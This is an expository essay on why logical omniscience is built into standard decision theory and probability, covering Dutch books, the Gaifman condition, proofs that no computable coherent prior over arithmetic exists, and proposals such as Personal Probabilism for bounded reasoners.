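# Logical non-omniscience and bounded rationality in static decision theory: why it has been hard to formalise

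## The standard theory and its assumption of logical omniscience

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its standard form combines a rule that ranks acts by their expected utility with a set of axioms under which degrees of belief behave like probabilities. Together they require the agent to know every logical consequence of what it believes, however long the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person or computer has it. It is hard to drop this requirement and still have a theory that determines what a limited agent should believe and choose at a given moment.

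### Expected utility and the probability axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* builds the choice rule from acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do, states are facts outside its control that affect the result, and outcomes are the results it cares about. Each outcome o has a utility U(o), a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is the average of these utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent does A:

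EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

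The probabilities in the sum are credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Since the trouble here concerns mathematics, it helps to state the axioms for sentences of a formal language, as Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, does. Fix a background theory, for instance Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Credences P are coherent relative to that theory if they meet three conditions:

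1. P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivial truth.
2. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Axiom 2 requires equivalent sentences to have equal probability, which is one part of logical omniscience. The other part, that every theorem has probability 1, follows because if the theory proves φ, then φ is equivalent to ⊤, so P(φ) = P(⊤) = 1.

Choosing other axioms does not remove the assumption of logical omniscience. Suppose one drops axiom 2 and starts instead from probability 1 for theorems and the rule that probabilities add up for incompatible sentences. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ and not-ψ are incompatible and one of them must hold, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) = 1. Since P(ψ) + P(not-ψ) = 1 as well, P(φ) = P(ψ).

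Both versions are based on the idea that probability is weight spread over possible worlds. A theorem is true in every world, so it gets all the weight, and equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they get the same weight. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* points out that this is harmless if the numbers represent objective probabilities, because equivalent claims really are equally probable. It becomes a problem when the numbers represent somebody's beliefs.

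Logical omniscience also arises wherever one claim entails another. If A entails B, a coherent agent is at least as confident of B as of A. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, count this as one of the two main sources of omniscience, along with certainty about tautologies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The axioms require this whether or not the agent has noticed the entailment. Logics of knowledge have the same defect in all-or-nothing form, since an agent who knows φ thereby knows all the consequences of φ. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces this defect to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka.

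### One bet on a digit of π

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, illustrate what this means for choice with a simple decision. An agent has two options. One gives a utility equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The other gives a utility of 0.6 for certain. The agent may know how to compute digits of π, but it cannot get that far because 10^100 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

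A long enough calculation would determine the digit, so either "the digit is 1" or its negation is a theorem. A coherent agent therefore has credence 1 or 0 in that sentence, and the expected utility of the first option equals that credence. The agent should take the first option if the digit is 1 and the option worth 0.6 if it is 0. The advice is therefore to compute the digit and then choose, which does not help an agent that cannot compute it.

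Most people would take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues report a strong intuition that this is rational, provided that nobody with the agent's computing power can predict such digits better than chance. That condition is plausible but unproved. As far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than randomly in fewer than roughly n steps. Yuan notes that it is also an open problem whether π is normal in base 10, meaning that its digits and blocks of digits occur with equal frequency in the long run. Even a proof of normality would only describe long-run frequencies, whereas the bet is on one particular digit, which is not random.

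The intuition is supported by a calculation in which credence 1/2 that the digit is 1 gives the first option an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than 0.6. This keeps the expected-utility rule but gives up coherence, because no credence function that is coherent relative to arithmetic assigns 1/2 to that sentence. In this example, at least, the choice rule works well when given a sensible credence, but the standard axioms exclude that credence.

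The digit example is artificial, but Oesterheld and colleagues give ordinary examples with the same structure: planning a route through many cities, playing a competitive game, or judging whether an encryption method is safe when its safety depends on an unproved mathematical claim.

### Empirical ignorance, logical ignorance and irrationality

The walker who does not know whether it will rain is empirically ignorant. She lacks information about the world, and looking out of the window would help. The agent facing the digit is logically ignorant, because it has not worked out the answer from what it already knows, and only calculation or proof would help. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that is certain of the exact mathematical description of its universe but still uncertain about most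 of what that description implies.

Irrationality is different again. A person is irrational if they have credence 1/2 that the digit is 1, care only about the payoff, and still take the digit over the 0.6. Neither an observation nor a long calculation would help them, because they already have everything they need to choose better.

The standard axioms allow for empirical ignorance but don't distinguish logical ignorance from irrationality. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a theorem is incoherent, and the standard theory treats incoherence as irrational. So a credence of 1/2 in the claim about the remote digit counts as irrational, just as a credence of 0.75 in rain combined with 0.30 in no rain does.

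Under logical ignorance, some credences are better than others, and coherence cannot explain the difference. In Yuan's example, a reasonable person who is asked whether some very large number N is prime, and has not yet run any divisibility tests, can use the prime number theorem to answer with a probability of about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230. An answer of 9 in 10 would be a much worse guess, although both answers are incoherent. New evidence can also bear on which credence is reasonable. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and they wanted to know how much more confident they should be.

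But a theory that drops logical omniscience risks excusing every logical failure. Skipper and Bjerring imagine an employee who knows that her boss is generous only on days when the boss cycles to work. She sees no bicycle in the rack and concludes that today is a bad day to ask for a raise. We would rightly fault her if she failed to draw that conclusion. Deleting axiom 2 would remove the grounds for doing so, because an agent could then give "it is wet and windy" and "it is windy and wet" quite different credences without breaking any rule. A good theory has to permit ignorance of the digit while still counting the missed inference about the bicycle as a mistake, and most of the subject's difficulty comes from trying to do both.

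One can also defend the axioms by treating coherence as an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* records several such replies to the complaint that the norms are too demanding for human beings; one is that it makes sense to strive for an ideal that nobody attains. ("Bayesian" is the usual name for the approach that models belief by probability.) Skipper and Bjerring agree that ideals deserve study, but add that philosophers disagree on whether coherence is a rational ideal at all. The reply does not seem to help much with the bet on π. The ideal agent has credence 0 or 1 in the digit. A limited agent that tried to resemble it without doing the calculation would have to pick 0 or 1 blindly, which seems worse than having credence 1/2.

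### Conditioning and Dutch books

The axioms so far constrain credences at a single time. The Bayesian rule for changing credences over time is conditioning. When an agent learns E, its new credence in A should be its old P(A and E) divided by its old P(E), provided P(E) is above zero. The agent's starting credences are called its prior. Suppose the walker, with credence 0.6 in rain, hears a forecast of rain, and believes that the forecaster predicts rain on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Her old credence that it would rain and that rain would be forecast was 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Her old credence that rain would be forecast was 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Her new credence in rain should therefore be 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

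Learning a theorem cannot change a coherent agent's credences in this way. If E is a theorem, then P(E) = 1 and P(A and E) = P(A), so dividing P(A and E) by P(E) just gives P(A). *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) uses this argument against attempts to give probabilities to conjectures. If the axioms prove or refute a conjecture, its probability is already 0 or 1, and a Bayesian has nothing to learn about it. If they do neither, its probability may lie in between, but no new theorem can change it.

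Real scientists do change their minds after a derivation. In 1915 Einstein derived the anomalous motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, from general relativity. Astronomers had known the data for at least fifty years. Einstein became more confident in his theory without making a new observation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as plainly reasonable. Philosophers discuss such cases as the problem of old evidence.

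Perhaps the most influential argument for keeping the axioms despite these consequences is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if A is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if A is false. It has then spent 105 dollars and will collect exactly 100. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this sort to conclude that credences should obey the probability axioms.

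An agent with credence 1/2 that the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 will pay 50 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it is. If the digit is in fact 0, the ticket cannot pay, so a single purchase guarantees a loss. If the digit is 1, the bookmaker sells the opposite ticket. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the general observation that, to guarantee a profit, a bookmaker needs only to know some logical fact that the reasoner does not, so immunity to every Dutch book requires logical omniscience.

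This criticism is weaker than it first appears. A bookmaker can exploit the credences 0.75 and 0.30 by adding two numbers, but to exploit a credence of 1/2 in the digit he has to know the digit, or he cannot tell which ticket to sell. A bookmaker with the same limits as the agent therefore cannot exploit the agent this way, and it is hard to see why an agent should count as irrational for being open to a bet that nobody around can find. Demski and Garrabrant mention one natural response, which is to weaken the test by allowing only bets that someone could construct with a quick computation.

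### Static and dynamic accounts

A static account specifies what an agent in a given situation should believe or choose at one moment. The standard theory is static because it determines which acts are best at that moment from the agent's prior, evidence and utilities. Conditioning is a rule for changing credences, but it still belongs to the static account because it determines the agent's credences at every step.

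A dynamic account applies to how an agent's beliefs or choices change over a long run, not to any single moment. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, for example, treats a reasoner's credences as daily prices for sentences and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. This is a condition on the whole sequence of prices. Oesterheld and colleagues impose a similar condition in their theory of choice, and they say explicitly that if remote binary digits of π are suitably unpredictable, a rational agent must eventually come to bet on them at even odds but need not do so "out-of-the-box".

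That gives no guidance to an agent that faces the bet on π only once, today. It leaves open the static question of what an agent should believe and do now if it cannot compute all the consequences of its beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can supply practical odds on, say, Goldbach's conjecture, but some who work on the problem disagree.

Philosophers of probability have asked the question since the 1960s. Garrabrant and colleagues name Good, Savage and Hacking among the early writers, and Glymour, Garber and Eells among those who took it up through the problem of old evidence. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reissued 2012) takes up Savage's complaint that the theory would require a person to compute a remote digit of π even when the computation costs more than the prize. Economists came to the question through bounded rationality, the study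 of choice by agents with limited capacities. Much of that literature aims to explain or improve human behaviour, so, as Oesterheld and colleagues remark, its standard of difficulty is different. Most people struggle to divide 1 by 17, for example, but a computer does not. The most recent group, which includes Demski and Garrabrant, works on agent foundations, a field that looks for a general theory of goal-directed systems, mainly with artificial ones in mind. An AI system that is part of the world it reasons about is smaller than that world, and even if it had a correct description of its surroundings, it could work out only a small share of what the description implies.

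## Why no computable probability function can respect all of arithmetic

A computer with enough time and memory could calculate the 10^100th digit of π and settle the bet on it. But no amount of time and memory would make an agent logically omniscient about arithmetic as a whole, because no program can give coherent credences to all the sentences of arithmetic.

### Putnam's two demands

The philosopher Hilary Putnam came to the problem through inductive logic, which tries to describe learning from experience by assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take two demands from papers he published from 1956 onwards. First, the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should at least contain arithmetic. Second, the probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner. Ideally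 a program could compute them, since Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a machine that learns regularities from data.

A program computes a probability function if, given any sentence and any margin of error, it eventually stops and outputs a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. Definability in arithmetic is a much weaker requirement. A probability function is definable if some formula of arithmetic picks out its approximate values. A formula about numbers can describe sentences because logicians code sentences as numbers. Every computable function is definable, and so are many functions that no program computes, such as the one that assigns 1 to each program that eventually halts and 0 to each program that runs forever.

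### Fixing the standard numbers

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, developed the framework that Mercier and colleagues take as their starting point. They begin with the language of arithmetic and add empirical predicates, such as "the nth toss lands heads". The 13th toss lands heads in some possible worlds and tails in others, but every world contains the same numbers, with the same addition and multiplication. A probability function must then meet three conditions:

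1. A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
2. If two sentences are never true together, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.
3. The probability that some number has a property F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers 0 to n has F.

Condition 3 is known as the Gaifman condition. In its counterpart for "every", the probability that all numbers have F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the numbers 0 to n all have it. For example, if the probability that the first n tosses all land heads falls towards 0.2 as n grows, then "every toss lands heads" must have probability 0.2.

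The framework gives an attractive account of learning about empirical questions. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1 according to the agent's own prior, enough evidence of the right kind drives the probability of a hypothesis to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. They call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. They also prove that a definable prior has to be more complex to be less dogmatic.

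The difficulty comes from the purely arithmetical sentences. The numbers are the same in every world, so each true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and each false one has probability 0. This is a stronger requirement than logical omniscience relative to PA, because it includes truths that PA cannot prove.

No such function is definable in arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of it, which is a contradiction. If a probability function of Gaifman and Snir's kind were definable in arithmetic, "P(φ) = 1" would be a formula that holds of exactly the true arithmetical sentences, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

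Gaifman and Snir knew this, so they measured a prior's complexity only by its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 lands tails", because these values determine all the others. By this measure many familiar priors are computable. For example, if a coin with bias p is tossed independently, a particular sequence of k heads and m tails has probability p^k × (1 − p)^m, which a program can compute if it can compute p.

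Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. A program can give the probabilities of the simple sentences, but not even a formula can extend them to the whole language. The objection seems especially strong for logical uncertainty, where the agent is unsure about the arithmetical sentences themselves. One could instead admit only a fragment of arithmetic, but Mercier and colleagues note that the priors are then computable only for sentences whose quantifiers all have a stated upper bound. The claim about the 10^100th digit of π can be put in that form, but Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has no such bound.

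### How the Gaifman condition turns probability into truth

An obvious next step is to allow worlds that contain more than the standard numbers. PA has non-standard models, which contain all the standard numbers plus further objects that come after all of them. A property can hold of every standard number in such a model and still fail for one of the extra objects.

Mercier and colleagues prove that conditions 1 and 2 imply the Gaifman condition, so one cannot drop that condition alone while keeping the standard numbers fixed. If every world contains just the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, "some number has F" is true in exactly those worlds where 0 has F, or 1 has F, or 2 has F, and so on. Its probability is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has F.

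Mercier and colleagues then try the opposite. They allow all models of PA, so that only provable sentences automatically have probability 1, but they keep the Gaifman condition. The probability function still gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood.

Goldbach's conjecture shows why. PA can check any single case, such as 10 = 3 + 7. If the conjecture is true, PA proves every case, so for every n the probability that it holds for all even numbers up to n is 1. The Gaifman condition sets the probability of the conjecture itself to the limit of these probabilities, which is also 1. If the conjecture is false, PA can verify a counterexample by a finite check, so PA refutes the conjecture and its probability is 0. The agent therefore has to be certain of the right answer, although nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The general proof repeats this step for sentences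 with more and more alternations of "every" and "some". Once the probabilities match the truth at one level, the Gaifman condition makes them match at the next. They therefore match at every level, and Tarski's theorem again shows that the function is undefinable.

The remaining option is to give up the Gaifman condition, but then an agent cannot learn some universal hypotheses by observing their instances. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) showed this in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* for higher-order logic, a language that can also generalise over properties and functions. Their result concerns hypotheses with a "separating" model, roughly one where the language has names for enough objects to tell different functions apart. An agent can become confident of all such hypotheses by observing their instances if and only if its prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives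 each sentence with a separating model a positive probability.

Their main example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Suppose an agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.2, but its probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.5 as n grows. This violates the Gaifman condition. After observing n black ravens, the agent's credence in the hypothesis is 0.2 divided by the probability that the first n are black, which never exceeds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The remaining 0.3 of probability is on worlds in which every raven named in the language is black but some unnamed raven is not. If the Gaifman condition held, the probability that the first n ravens are black would fall towards 0.2 instead, and the agent's credence in the hypothesis would tend to 1.

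The condition that lets an agent learn general laws from their instances also makes its credences about arithmetic undefinable.

### Respecting provability alone

Mercier and colleagues next drop the Gaifman condition, so the agent no longer has to know truths that PA cannot prove. They require only coherence relative to PA, which they express in two axioms. The first gives every theorem of PA probability 1. The second says that if PA proves two sentences incompatible, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities.

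Some definable functions satisfy these axioms. To build one, we start with PA and go through all the sentences in a fixed order. We add each sentence to the theory unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case we add its negation. The result is a complete consistent extension of PA, meaning a theory that includes PA, contains no contradiction, and contains either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ. We then give probability 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to the rest.

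No program can always tell whether the theory so far refutes a given sentence. But a program can search for a refutation, assume meanwhile that there is none, and revise its later choices if it finds one. Its answer about any particular sentence changes only finitely often, which makes the function limit-computable (Δ2 in logicians' notation). However, there is no way to tell when an answer has changed for the last time.

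A prior that assigns only 0s and 1s is not much use, because conditioning cannot change it. So Mercier and colleagues build several complete theories from different empirical assumptions and take a weighted average. For example, one theory might include "the first toss lands heads" and have weight 0.3, while another includes its negation and has weight 0.7. Seeing the toss shifts all the weight to one theory, which changes the agent's credence in every sentence on which the two theories disagree. The average is still coherent and limit-computable, but Mercier and colleagues consider it useless to a reasoner who must stop at a finite time.

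Their last theorem is that no computable function satisfies even these two axioms. The proof supposes that there is a program that computes such a function P, and uses it to do something that Gödel showed to be impossible:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.
2. Since P(φ₁) + P(not-φ₁) = 1, at least one of the two has positive probability. Compute both with increasing precision until one of them is definitely above zero, and write that one down. The search always ends. It never has to confirm that a probability is exactly zero, which might take forever.
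3. Call the sentence just written down K. Since P(K) = P(K and φ₂) + P(K and not-φ₂), and P(K) is positive, at least one of the two terms is positive. Find one by the same search and write down φ₂ or not-φ₂ accordingly.
4. Continue in this way through the whole list, so that the conjunction of everything written down so far always has positive probability.
5. PA cannot refute any finite part of what has been written down, because a conjunction that PA refutes has probability 0. The theorems of PA are all included, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the procedure never selects it. The sentences written down therefore form a complete consistent extension of PA.
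6. A program produces this theory, since every step consists of computing values of P. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes PA is complete if a program can list its axioms. So there is no program that computes P.

The argument applies to any agent whose credences come from a program, regardless of the program's speed or memory use. Its only assumption about those credences is that they are coherent relative to PA.

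### Approximating from one side, or with errors

An agent might not need to compute P(φ) fully. A program could instead produce lower bounds that rise towards the true value, without indicating how close they are. This might seem to suit mathematics, where the set of known theorems only grows.

But one can run the program on both φ and not-φ. Suppose it has so far found that P(φ) is at least 0.58 and P(not-φ) is at least 0.41. Coherence requires P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ), so P(φ) must lie between 0.58 and 0.59. As the two lower bounds rise, they approach numbers that add up to 1, so this gap shrinks toward zero and the program can compute P(φ) to any precision. A program that approximated a coherent function from below would therefore make that function computable, which is impossible, so no such program exists. Upper bounds fail for the same reason. The argument does not apply to a limit-computable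 function, because the guesses for such a function can move both up and down and so give no bound at any stage.

Tolerating large errors does not help either, because no program can give every sentence provable in PA a credence above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a credence below 1/2. For any program that assigns credences, Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "this program gives D a credence of 1/2 or less". If the program gives D a credence above 1/2, PA can verify the calculation and refute D, so the credence should have been below 1/2. If the program gives D a credence of 1/2 or less, PA can verify that and prove D, so the credence should have been above 1/2.

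Every program that gives a credence to each sentence of arithmetic must therefore violate the axioms somewhere. The practical question is which violations to allow. Mercier and colleagues suggest that one option is to assign probability to "impossible worlds", which need not be consistent.

### Building a prior from random sentences

There is a more informative limit-computable prior than an average of a few hand-picked theories. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), defines a prior over theories by a random process and shows that it can be approximated. The process starts from a set of axioms, for instance PA, and repeats two steps forever:

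1. Draw a sentence at random, with a chance proportional to 2^(−length), so that short sentences come up more often.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.

With probability 1, the process eventually draws every sentence. It keeps each one unless the sentences already kept refute it, so each run produces a complete consistent extension of PA. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ belongs to this final theory. Theorems have probability 1, because no run keeps the negation of a theorem. If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, the probability of φ is strictly between 0 and 1, since the first draw could be either φ or not-φ.

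The prior thus covers every theory that is consistent with PA, and it gives more weight to theories with short axioms. But like every limit-computable coherent function, it violates the Gaifman condition. An example is the sentence "PA is consistent", which amounts to "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". Assuming PA is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove this sentence, so its negation is consistent with PA and has positive probability. Yet for each number, PA proves that the number does not code such a proof. Every instance therefore has probability 1, while the general claim has probability below 1. Since the agent is already certain of every instance, checking them one by one will never make it more confident of the general claim.

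No program can carry out the consistency check, but a program can approximate it by searching for a contradiction for t steps and keeping the sentence if none turns up. For small t, the search finds no contradiction in either "the digit is 1" or "the digit is 0" for the remote digit of π, so the process can keep whichever it draws first. If the two sentences are equally long, the estimated probability that the digit is 1 should be near 1/2. Once t is large enough to compute the digit, the estimate moves to 0 or 1.

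The estimates at a given stage need not be coherent, even though they eventually converge to something coherent. An approximation could output nonsense for the first trillion steps and still have the same limit. So although this process resembles what one would want from a limited reasoner, convergence alone does not show that the estimate at stage t is a sensible credence for an agent that can think for t steps.

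Others have changed how the process draws its sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version, developed by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and the post's author, that samples Turing machines (idealised computer programs) instead of individual sentences. A single draw can then add a whole theory, even one with infinitely many axioms. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues, in a proof sketch with a gap, that the resulting prior does not predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it.

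Hutter and colleagues construct their prior by listing all the sentences that have a separating model and choosing one such model for each. The ith model gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), and the weights add up to 1. The probability of φ is the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true. Each sentence on the list is true in the model chosen for it, so its probability is positive. The prior also satisfies the Gaifman condition, so an agent with this prior can learn that all ravens are black.

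Demski's prior lacks that ability in general, but one can at least approximate the prior. Hutter and colleagues' construction cannot have both advantages for arithmetic. If one conditions their prior on the Peano axioms, and numerals such as 0, 1 and 2 are in effect the only names for numbers, then Mercier and colleagues' result implies that its credences about arithmetic match the truth, and so are not even limit-computable. Hutter and colleagues give a procedure that assigns probabilities to one sentence after another, but they point out that it is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences are satisfiable. They call the reasoning agent they sketch "fictitious" and leave approximating it as an open problem.

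### Finite problems

Propositional logic, whose sentences combine basic claims with "and", "or" and "not", is a fair test of the objection that real agents only ever deal with finitely many claims and that all the trouble comes from infinity. With n basic claims, there are 2^n ways for them to be true or false. A program can go through them all, so full coherence is computable in this setting.

A set of credences is coherent if one can distribute a total weight of 1 over these 2^n combinations so that each credence equals the total weight of the combinations in which its sentence is true. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B". The combination in which both are true must have weight 0.2. That leaves 0.5 for A without B and 0.4 for B without A, so the three weights add up to 1.1, which exceeds the total allowed. The credences are therefore incoherent, although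 each looks reasonable on its own.

Checking whether credences are coherent is easy with two basic claims, but 100 basic claims have about 10^30 combinations of truth values, and there is good reason to doubt that a much faster method exists for all cases. If an agent's only stated credence is P(φ) = 1, for some long sentence φ, checking it requires finding out whether φ is satisfiable. If some combination makes φ true, the credence is coherent, since the agent can put all the weight on that combination. If no combination does, coherence requires P(φ) = 0.

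Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A fast method for it would yield fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design, for which decades of work have not produced one. Checking coherence is at least as hard as satisfiability, which makes it NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and many sets of credences are easy to check. Nobody has proved that a fast general method is impossible. Unlike the result for arithmetic, the result for propositional logic is therefore about computing time, but the time required could be too long for an agent with only a few hundred basic claims to track.

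## Credences for reasoners with limited logic

Every program that assigns credences to the sentences of arithmetic breaks the probability axioms somewhere, so a limited agent needs a weaker requirement that it can meet. The oldest approach keeps the probability calculus but weakens the logic behind it, so that a sentence must have probability 1 only if the agent has proved it or could easily do so. Philosophers who take this approach disagree mostly about which proofs an agent should have to recognise.

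### The premises of the Dutch book argument

The Dutch book argument seems to rule this approach out from the start, because an agent that gives a theorem less than probability 1 will accept bets that are certain to lose. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, shows where one can resist it. He leaves open which possible worlds we should look at when we check whether a set of bets loses, and calls the set of them W. With one tacit step made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

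1. An agent with credence p in X should pay any amount below p × S for a ticket that pays S if X is true and nothing otherwise.
2. If the agent should accept each of several tickets, it should accept all of them together.
3. It is irrational to make a series of choices if some other series would leave the agent better off at every world in W. Refusing every ticket is always an option, so it is irrational to buy tickets that together lose money at every world in W.
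4. By a theorem of de Finetti, credences are safe from such a loss if and only if they are a weighted average of the worlds in W. Here each world is a list of numbers, with 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one.
5. If W contains exactly the logically possible worlds, these weighted averages are exactly the credences that obey the probability axioms.

One can question the betting premises. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, thinks that bets measure belief in mathematical claims as well as they measure belief about the weather, but points out that a bet on a claim with neither a proof nor a refutation has no defined outcome. He therefore considers only problems that some program can decide. The claim about the remote digit of π is decidable in this sense.

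Step 5 introduces logical omniscience. If the 10^100th binary digit of π is 0, no logically possible world has a 1 there, so a ticket on 1 counts as a sure loss even though the agent cannot recognise it as one.

Pettigrew asks why W should contain just these worlds. If it contained only the actual world, everyone who made a losing bet would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the choice that turns out best. Expanding W to include every metaphysically possible world is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there is no possible world in which they had different teachers, but someone who doesn't know that he changed his name is not irrational to bet as if there were. In Pettigrew's view, being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective. If that excuses ignorance about Ture, it seems it should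 also excuse ignorance of a proof that one has had no chance to find.

### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

Hacking's 1967 repair lets W contain the worlds that are "personally possible" for the agent, meaning those it has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Hacking identified these with the worlds compatible with what the agent knows, whereas Pettigrew avoids the notion of knowledge and requires only that the agent has not ruled them out. Either way, a personally possible world can be logically impossible. For example, a world that obeys the axioms of arithmetic and yet has a largest prime may be personally possible for someone who has never seen Euclid's proof that the primes never run out.

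The Dutch book argument then supports a weaker norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism: an agent's credences should be a weighted average of her personally possible worlds. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.2 in C, where C is the sentence "A or B", but she has not yet noticed this. All eight combinations of truth values are personally possible for her, and any three credences are a weighted average of those eight, so her credences are permissible. Once she notices what C is, the four combinations in which C has the wrong truth value are ruled out, and her credence in C must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If she later learns that A and B are incompatible, the combination in which both are true is also ruled out, and her credence in C must be exactly 0.9. As she discovers more logical facts, her credences must meet more of the requirements of the ordinary probability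 axioms.

The statistician I. J. Good had a related idea, which he called dynamic probability. This is a probability that changes through thinking, without new empirical information. His standard example was chess. Everything that determines who would win with perfect play is already on the board, but a player can reasonably revise her probability of winning as she looks further ahead. On Hacking's account, each line of play she works through removes some personally possible worlds.

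The repair also works without betting. Pettigrew gives a parallel argument based on accuracy, adapted from one by James Joyce. It rules out a set of credences if another set is closer to the truth at every world in W, as measured, for instance, by the sum of the squared errors. Credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A have a total squared error of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275 are slightly more accurate in both cases, with errors of 0.15125 and 1.05125.

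Predd and colleagues proved that the credences which escape this criticism are again the weighted averages of worlds in W, so whether an agent escapes it still depends on W. An agent with credence 1/2 in each value of the remote digit has a squared error of 0.5 whichever value is right. If only the true value is possible, credences of 1 in that value and 0 in the other have no error, so the agent is open to the criticism. If both values are personally possible, the agent escapes it, because any credences with a smaller error at one world have a larger error at the other.

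### How much the weaker norm permits

Pettigrew argues that Personal Probabilism can still forbid some credences for a given person, even though any sentence could be false at some world that somebody has not ruled out. He has taught logic for years and has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". His reasoning normally makes him certain of the result, but if that process failed and left him with credence 0.5, he would violate the norm.

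The norm is still very permissive towards people who have not reasoned at all. Someone who has done nothing to find out whether a large number N is prime may have a credence of 9/10 that it is, or of 1/ln N. Pettigrew responds that an agent is open to criticism for not thinking if it expects the benefit of thinking to outweigh the time and effort. This explains why we blame people for missing easy inferences and excuse them for missing hard ones. However, the agent calculates the benefit from its own credences. If it is already certain, for no good reason, of what the reasoning would show, it expects no benefit and has no obligation to check.

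MacFie suggests the stricter standard of scoring a whole method for assigning credences on a range of questions. He argues that it makes no sense to score a method on a single question, because the best credence in a decidable claim is always its truth value, and some program has that answer written into it. So he fixes a limit on computing time, assumes a probability distribution over the questions, and prefers the method with the best average score among those within the limit. If the questions are whether randomly chosen numbers near 10^100 are prime, a method that always answers 1/230, roughly the share of primes at that size, has an average squared error of about 0.004, compared with about 0.81 for one that always answers 9/10.

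This explains why 1/ln N is the better guess, which neither coherence nor Personal Probabilism does. But the result depends on the class of questions. If the agent's questions came from a cryptographer who mostly asks about primes, 9/10 might be the better answer. MacFie accepts that the choice of class is one source of subjectivity. A claim such as Goldbach's conjecture has no obvious class of similar questions, and he excludes claims that might be undecidable.

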